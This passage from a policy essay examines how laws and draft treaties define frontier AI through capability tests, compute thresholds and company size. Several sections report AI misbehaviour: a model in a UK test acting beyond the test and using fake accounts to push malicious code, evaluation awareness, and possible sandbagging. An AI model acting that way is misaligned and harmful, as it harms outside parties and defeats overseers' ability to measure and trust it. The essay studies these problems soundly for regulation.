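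The forum's wording and that of Brundage and colleagues also differ when a company does not release its best model. The forum compares a model only with widely deployed ones, so an unreleased model does not raise the threshold for other companies. Brundage and colleagues do not limit the state of the art to released models, but a rival could hardly work out how far it was behind a model it had never seen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a case in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In mid-July, its most capable model was an internal one called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than its Claude Mythos 5.

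An absolute definition instead names an ability and covers every model that has it, no matter how many do. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds of this kind for "automation of AI R&D" and for the "development of novel biological and chemical weapons". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, used a more specific description when it assessed Mythos 5 in June, asking in effect whether the model could "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

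One proposed treaty text defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability, so the text adds a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond certain limits is trying to build superintelligence. Like the purpose clause in the Convention, the named ability explains why the ban exists, while the limits determine who has broken the ban.

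Absolute definitions can be vague too. A model that explains a published laboratory technique gives some help with making a biological weapon, but so does a textbook. The drafter has to specify how much help counts, what kind of person receives it, and what that person could have done without the model.

### One model over two years

Suppose a company releases Model A in January 2027, and it is the best model in the world at that time. A relative rule uses either of the one-year wordings above. An absolute rule covers any model that can complete a four-week AI research project without human help. To keep the ranking simple, the relative rule compares all models using the same standard software.

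| Date | What happens | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The company releases A, which can complete one-week projects but not four-week ones | covers A | does not cover A |
| July 2027 | A competitor releases B, which is better but also cannot complete four-week projects | covers A | does not cover A |
| January 2028 | A's developer gives it better research software and more inference compute, and it completes four-week projects | covers A | covers A |
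| August 2028 | B has been widely available for more than a year | does not cover A | covers A |
| January 2029 | Customers still use A | does not cover A | covers A |

The relative rule covers A for a year while A cannot do the work that worries the legislator, then stops covering it about seven months after A becomes able to do that work. A left the class in the summer of 2028 because B was then a year old, although nothing had made A safer.

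There is some case for no longer covering A. By August 2028 a criminal who could not get A might use B instead, and the public would have had 19 months of experience with A. METR (2026) gave some weight to such experience in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public. But experience is a better guide to common harms than to rare ones. A year of ordinary use would reveal a model's tendency to write faulty code, but not necessarily what would happen if a skilled group tried to make a pathogen with its help.

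The absolute rule has the opposite defect, since systems hardly ever drop out of its coverage. If small, cheap models can complete four-week research projects in 2032, the rule will cover all of them, and the regulator will have to supervise far more systems than it planned for. The legislator will then have to raise the threshold or accept the larger class.

Relative definitions also depend on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would be in scope if benchmark scores stopped rising quickly. This seems truer of the forum's definition than of their own auditing definition. Suppose nobody improves on B for three years. A new model that equals B would not be a frontier model under the forum's definition, because it does not outperform B. The auditing definition would cover it because it matches the state of the art, so the class could grow as other companies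 caught up.

### Saturated tests

Applying either kind of definition requires testing the models, and the tests become less useful as models improve. A benchmark saturates when the best models complete nearly all of its tasks, after which it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated, so its finding about what the models could do depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated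 research had saturated too.

When models saturate a benchmark, a relative rule can no longer rank them by their scores. If six models each complete 98 per cent of the tasks, nobody can tell from the scores which of them is more than a year behind. The regulator then needs a harder benchmark, which may rank the models differently because it emphasises different skills. A model can then enter or leave the class because the regulator chose a different test.

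Tests may not show whether a model meets an absolute rule, which does not depend on what competitors' models can do. A model that completes every task in a saturated test has shown that it can do those tasks, but the law may cover something considerably harder. A set of one-week projects, for example, cannot settle whether a model could manage a four-week one. Rule-makers may also change the ability they name. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

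### New abilities in an old model

A model's abilities are less fixed than a munition's features. A SMArt 155 shell built with two submunitions will still have two after ten years in storage. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, can change the threat while the model stays the same. Further training can also change the threat, as can extra inference compute, as with model A in 2028.

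Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so it should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they fail. They also count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends the abilities of somebody else's model, for instance by training it further or giving it tools. That seems right, but it is awkward for a law, because the firm that trained the model may not know what its customer has added, and the customer may not know that the addition has pushed the system past a legal threshold.

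A drafter also has to decide whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack. Customers normally use the model with these filters on, but a thief who copied it could remove them. A law concerned with theft should therefore require testing without safeguards, although this makes the product on sale look more dangerous than it usually is.

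### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

A failed task is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. METR had this difficulty with Mythos 5 when it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish the limit. Doing so by testing alone would have required developing more hard tasks.

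METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. The results also fitted the general trend of progress, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for this conclusion. This is a sensible expert judgement, but it is much less certain than a count of the submunitions in an opened shell. METR said that a more confident judgement would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

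Repeating a test gives only limited assurance. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. At a rate of 3 per cent, a determined user who tried 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. For a task where success is obvious, such as breaking into a computer, one success may be enough. The 3 per cent figure also applies only to the instructions and tools that the tester used, much as the M85's results in Norway applied only to hard ground.

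Much of the evidence also comes from the company being assessed. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This arrangement is acceptable in a voluntary scheme, but a regulator would need its own access before it could contradict a company in court.

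Greater access may not produce a clear answer. For a later assessment, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explained that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

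If that threshold had been a legal one, with a duty to tell the government as soon as a model crossed it, specialists with unusually good access would still have been unable to settle whether the duty applied nearly four months after 15 July. A court could not have settled it from the published record either, because the best evidence was missing from it.

### Models that behave differently under test

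Test results are also less reliable if a model acts differently when it has signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted behaviour. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

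The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and its internet connection on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test.

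These cases are indirect evidence here, because they concern what a model tends to do, while a capability-based definition depends on what it can do. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test might also deliberately perform worse in one, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low score would then not show a lack of ability. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in the limitations of its August report, where it says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

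In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, conducted for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement depended mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. Limits on ability are the hardest kind of finding to establish, and four months earlier METR had been unable to find an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities by testing. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have given a firmer answer in either direction.

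Which models a law covers depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability, probably no leading developer can, and the law covers every frontier model and many weaker ones. If the regulator must prove that a model has the ability, the law misses any model whose ability nobody has yet brought out. A reasonable middle course is to cover a model when a test finds the ability, but not to exempt it when a test doesn't. The legislator still needs another way to decide which models are safe to leave out.

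### The case for a moving line

Brundage and colleagues knew about most of these problems but chose capability because it is more directly related to risk than computing power or spending. A legislator who names a dangerous ability does not have to predict how engineers will produce it. For example, a definition based on the ability to kill over a wide area would have covered Elbit's single-warhead shell, along with much ordinary artillery.

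A capability rule can also give developers better incentives. The most obvious way to escape an absolute rule is to build a model that cannot do the dangerous task, which is what the legislator wants. By contrast, adding 600 grams to a Skeet would help its maker meet the Convention's criteria without making the weapon safer for civilians. A developer could still try to cheat by training the model to fail the official test, so the incentive depends on how hard the test is to cheat.

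A moving line can also be an advantage. People understand the newest and most capable models least, because they are new. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in frontier safety evaluations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. A relative definition directs those few people to the newest models and releases older ones without a vote in parliament. This is a good reason to let model A eventually drop out of an audit requirement, but not out of a ban. A model that was too dangerous to sell in 2027 should not become legal because a competitor has built a more dangerous one.

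The remaining argument is that a vague standard is harder to design around than a number. A company can stop just short of a numerical limit, but if the law forbids giving "substantial help" with a biological weapon, a cautious company will leave a margin because it can't tell exactly where the limit is. Courts regularly apply such standards, for example in deciding whether a driver took reasonable care, and the standards can cover conduct that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

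But courts, not drivers, decide what reasonable care means, whereas AI companies have largely been interpreting their own standards. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, and the median score was 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. An outsider often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. In California, a large developer can be fined up to a million dollars for violating its own framework, but it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

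Companies can also rewrite such standards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but an outside body would be better placed to judge when flexibility has become a retreat from safety commitments.

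Stelling and colleagues add that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. A relative definition of frontier AI need not have this effect, because a law can compare models with their rivals to decide which ones need an audit and still hold all of those models to the same fixed safety standard.

Brundage and colleagues propose triage, in which technically skilled regulators quickly exempt systems that the definition catches unnecessarily. They would also let regulators or legislators revise the threshold, and they suggest separate thresholds for specific dangers, since a narrow model trained on biological data could be dangerous despite poor general scores. These repairs are sensible, but they all need a regulator with expert staff. Companies would also still not know before training whether the law will cover the finished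 model, because a relative definition depends on what competitors release and an absolute one depends on tests that nobody can run until the model exists. Brundage and colleagues accept that an imperfect proxy is often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators more commonly use computing power, revenue or spending.

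## Training compute as a technical criterion

Several laws and draft treaties already cover an AI model if its training compute exceeds a fixed number of operations. This technical criterion can be applied without testing what the model can do.

Training compute is harder to verify than the Convention's features. Anyone who opens a shell can count the submunitions, but nobody can tell from a trained model's parameters how many operations produced them. A regulator therefore has to rely on the developer's records or monitor the chips itself.

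### How developers count the operations

Developers can calculate total training compute from the model's design. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the computer performs roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

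Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 H100s run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations.

Both results could describe the same training run. The chips need about 26 days to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the developer may have spent the other four days repeating work after hardware failures. The run would then be just below 10²⁵ by one method and just above it by the other, so a law has to specify which method to use.

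A criterion based on training compute also needs a definition of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with one of the more careful definitions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone building AI far more intelligent than humans. Their definition covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't lower the figure by changing the number format.

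### Why lawmakers chose it

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a regulator can apply the threshold without waiting to see what the model does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three advantages of compute over data or algorithms as a target for regulation: large training runs need buildings and electricity that others can detect, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the operations can be counted.

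Researchers had also found that language models improved fairly predictably as developers increased their size, data and compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises compute thresholds but also explains their appeal. This finding made a compute budget look like a one-number summary of how advanced a model was, and officials already knew how to license and inspect chips.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. They use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

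A high threshold also means that most developers never have to deal with the regulator. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours if the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. At two dollars an hour, the run would cost about 14 million dollars, far more than a hobbyist or most university departments could spend.

### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) still listed this threshold as in force in September 2026. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can rebut the presumption, but it has to argue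 that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, much as the owners of cluster munitions had to make the case for excluding their weapons in the Oslo Process.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later training. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is much the same. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

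In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested how accurate the reporting would be if developers wanted to evade it.

Congress is still considering a replacement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, and Trahan was among its first cosponsors. Restrepo (2026) thinks the act could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. The act's duties would vary with developer size, according to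 Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

### Thresholds in draft treaties

Proposals for international agreements use compute both to regulate training and to ban it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

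| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Computing speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Computing speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
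| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The limits on computing speed determine how quickly anyone could exceed the limits on training compute. A computer running at Aguirre's maximum speed would need about four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one at the limit set by Miotti and colleagues would need more than three years, giving other governments more time to notice and respond.

The training compute thresholds in the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and say that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. The Dublin negotiators also set their limit of ten submunitions without a study of harm, but their options were much closer together: ten, or perhaps two or five.

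### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Before a run of more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give access to its data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

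The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban with a small unmonitored cluster.

Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing chatbots, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and companies could run them in monitored data centres. Anyone could train small models, or adapt existing ones within the limits. The treaty's technical body could authorise larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The draft's limits apply to future training because recalling already published models is impractical, so a treaty that took effect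 later would leave more capable models available.

The ban would be strict even by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that also set limits below existing levels, such as the 1922 naval treaty that made its signatories scrap warships. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) nonetheless names the draft as one possible basis for a deal with China.

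Any limit on single runs also needs a rule for adding runs together. Fifty runs on the same model, each just under 10²² FLOP, would total nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times the draft's limit on further training.

### What a threshold covers after three years

A fixed compute threshold covers different abilities over time because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. If an ability takes C training operations today and that requirement falls by a factor of k each year, it will take C/kᵗ operations after t years. Scher and colleagues put k at 3, based on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years.

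The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a slower and a faster rate for comparison.

| Yearly factor k | A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in three years would match one trained today with | To keep covering the same ability, the threshold would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²² |

At the middle rate, a developer three years from now could train a model just within the EU's threshold that matches a model that would exceed California's threshold today. At the same rate, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ could have matched DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

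The estimate of 3 is an average of past progress and may be too low now. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could speed up the search for better algorithms if it takes over much of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A single discovery could therefore leave a legal threshold badly out of date, even if the legislature reviewed it every three years.

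Ansari's hardware study reports that frontier training compute doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 64 over three years. If the largest run today used 10²⁶ FLOP and that trend continued, the largest in three years would use 6.4 × 10²⁷. A model at the EU threshold would then use about 1/640 of the compute of the largest run, down from a tenth today.

This is why some experts want to raise the threshold and others want to lower it. Ansari cites advice on the EU Act in which Alexander Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a threshold must fall to keep covering dangerous capabilities. Raising it makes sense if the law is meant for models near the frontier, and lowering it makes sense if the law is meant for a fixed level of danger, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

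David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the frontier view in October 2026, when he attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that set a threshold of 10²⁵. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right that many more companies will reach 10²⁵ as chips get cheaper. But if training keeps getting more efficient, their models will also be able to do what only the largest models can do now, and a legislator worried about a particular danger might want to cover them.

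### What the total leaves out

A training compute threshold can miss capable models even on the day a law takes effect. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, and R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. That is less than half the EU's threshold, yet Gupta and Reddie call R1 state of the art. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would need grounds other than the presumption.

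Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, can produce a more capable model with less training. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 10²⁴, the small model's own total is well below the EU and California thresholds, although much of its ability comes from the larger run. A law could add the larger model's total to the smaller one's, but then every modest chatbot trained on a few thousand of those answers would also count as a frontier model.

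Later training causes a different problem when several companies work on the same model. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The finished model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although neither company used that much. A rule based on the cumulative total covers it, provided the second company can find out how much compute the first one used. *Beyond Training* also cites research by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos on ways to get below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

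The total also leaves out inference compute. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts will produce at least one about 87 per cent of the time. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that makes heavy use of inference. In September 2026 he found that none of the thresholds he compared, from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, took inference into account.

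### Chips designed to fit a limit

US export controls provide the clearest case of a company designing a product around a compute limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing power but connections that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similar adaptation of the H100.

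Nvidia could avoid the restriction by reducing whichever feature mattered least to its customers, because a chip was restricted only if it exceeded both limits. The Convention's list has the opposite effect, since a munition must have all five features to escape the ban. The M999 shell has few enough submunitions but is still banned because it lacks at least one of the other features.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as strong models that Chinese companies built on chips US export controls allowed. The controls may have made these models slower or more expensive to build, but they did not prevent companies from building them.

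A year after the first rule, the United States stopped using connection speed as a criterion, so the new restrictions also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but a large, fast memory that makes it good at running trained models. The limit on processing power thus encouraged a chip suited to inference, a use of compute that the training thresholds do not cover.

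AI developers may have less reason to stay just below a training threshold than chipmakers had to stay just below the export limits. Exceeding the EU's threshold brings audits and paperwork, whereas exceeding the export limits meant losing sales to China. A company that expects a larger training run to produce a much better model will often accept these requirements. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be much stronger under a treaty that banned training above it.

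### Defenders and critics

Researchers disagree about whether training compute is an adequate criterion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes some who favour well-designed compute thresholds, others who would avoid thresholds, which they consider poor proxies for risk, and a third group who would use them only with measures more closely tied to risk.

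Defenders of training-compute thresholds argue mainly on practical grounds. Bommasani notes that measuring post-deployment use might reveal more about risk, but that training compute can be measured more reliably. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, citing the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

Sara Hooker, a leading critic of compute thresholds, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Gupta and Reddie go further, arguing that the thresholds distract governments from the systems that armies actually use. Ukrainian forces run models with only millions of parameters on small computers, and researchers have found a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied warships.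 Training such systems takes far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

These examples refute the claim that restricting compute prevents dangerous AI in general. They are a weaker objection to a frontier AI law, which does not have to cover every military use of AI. Hooker's criticism is harder to answer, because a frontier law relies on a connection between training compute and danger, and R1 shows that this connection is already loose.

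Gupta and Reddie also argue that a threshold is easy to bargain away when nobody has specified what harm it should prevent. Their example is the US decision in December 2025 to allow sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. If the purpose had been stated more clearly, officials might have had to explain why the danger had diminished, though this would hardly have stopped a government that wanted the sales.

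The third group seems right. *Beyond Training* recommends using a threshold as a first screen to pick out models for closer examination. This use suits a number that is available early but often wrong. A law then needs another way to deal with the models the screen misses.

### Repairing the threshold

A legislature could make the threshold fall automatically by a factor of k each year. Companies would know the schedule in advance, but it would be only as accurate as the estimate of k, and the threshold would cover more developers, including smaller ones, every year.

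Falling thresholds are also harder to enforce under a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a data centre equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s resembles an ordinary commercial building, yet at 40 per cent of its top speed it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms, which would keep k low enough for the treaty's limits to remain useful. This fits their aim of halting progress but is far too drastic for a law that only requires audits.

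Another fix is to combine compute with other criteria, such as the results of capability evaluations. If the law covers only models that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and also show a dangerous ability in testing, it leaves out large but harmless models but still misses small dangerous ones. If either condition is enough, the law can cover small dangerous models, but someone has to find and test them. The EU's approach is a workable compromise, since the compute threshold settles most cases and the Commission can add a model for other reasons.

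The law can also cover companies instead of models. A developer would be covered based on its revenue, its spending on AI research or its total computing power, and its duties would apply to all its advanced models. This would address much of what is missed by measuring each model's training compute. A covered company could not avoid its duties by distilling a large model into a small one, and its unreleased models would be covered too. Revenue and spending also change more slowly than training methods, and companies already keep accounts of both.

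Company size is an even more distant proxy for danger than compute. A retailer with ten billion dollars in revenue may train only a system that forecasts demand for shoes, while a small company could build a very capable model with borrowed money and efficient methods. California's law excludes the retailer because a large developer must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But a startup with 200 million dollars in revenue has lighter duties than a large developer with an equally capable model. A company might also divide its work among subsidiaries, so the law has to count affiliates together, as California's does.

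The latest American proposals leave open whether rules should cover models or companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. It sets no compute, capability or revenue threshold for the laboratories these principles would apply to. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes them as proposals for "all frontier AI companies", which leaves Congress to decide which companies those are.

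Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The June draft in Congress would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Under Amodei's approach, a company could be below the federal threshold and above a state's, or the reverse if one law counted compute and the other revenue. Sacks said that some ideas in the October bill could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". He and Amodei might therefore agree on some of the duties but disagree about whether they should apply to companies outside the largest few, which are almost all companies.

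## Drafting a design-feature exclusion for AI

A legislature can spare harmless systems from AI rules by raising the compute threshold, or by keeping the threshold low and excluding systems whose design makes serious harm unlikely, as the Convention does with smart submunitions. The clause below applies the structure of Article 2(2) to AI. It is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

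> *Illustrative clause*
>
> 1. "Covered system" means an AI system containing a model whose training, including the training of any model from which it derives, took more than 10²⁴ operations in any number format.
>
> 2. It does not mean a system that, in order to avoid large-scale misuse and the loss of human control, has all of the following characteristics:
>
>    (a) its models learned only from data in one subject domain listed in the annex;
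>
>    (b) it cannot act on anything outside itself until a person approves the action;
>
>    (c) it cannot write or run program code, or change the parameters of any AI model;
>
>    (d) it stores, in language that people can read, any reasoning it writes out before an answer;
>
>    (e) it has a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the model does.

Paragraph 1 sets the broad rule, with a threshold low enough to cover the leading chatbots. Paragraph 2 opens with a purpose clause that names two harms, then excludes from the definition only systems that have all five features. The draft does not specify what developers of covered systems must do. The law might require an audit or a licence, or ban the systems.

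Existing drafts handle harmless uses differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and has no list of technical features that exclude a system. It would instead let a council of 15 states authorise particular activities, such as training for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote. These authorisations would be exemptions rather than exclusions, because the treaty would still cover the activity and a new international agency could supervise it.

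### Where the features come from

The single-domain and approval features come from efforts to identify what makes AI dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, who also proposed a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP, sees the greatest risk in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out long tasks with little supervision, a general one works across many subjects, and an intelligent one matches human experts at what it does best. He would impose the strictest liability on developers of systems with all three properties, and would be more lenient with those who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive.

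Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control accidents. They propose building a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and pursue no goals.

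In the illustrative clause, the single-domain feature limits generality, and the approval feature limits autonomy and affordances. No feature limits intelligence, because measuring it would require the capability tests that a feature list is meant to avoid.

Both proposals reverse the logic of Article 2(2)(c). Three dangerous properties, each present or absent, give eight possible combinations. A rule that covers only systems with all three properties applies to one combination, while a rule that exempts only systems with none of them applies to seven. A superhuman chess program that plays unsupervised is narrow, so Aguirre would treat it leniently, but a rule modelled on the Convention would cover it if its training compute was high enough.

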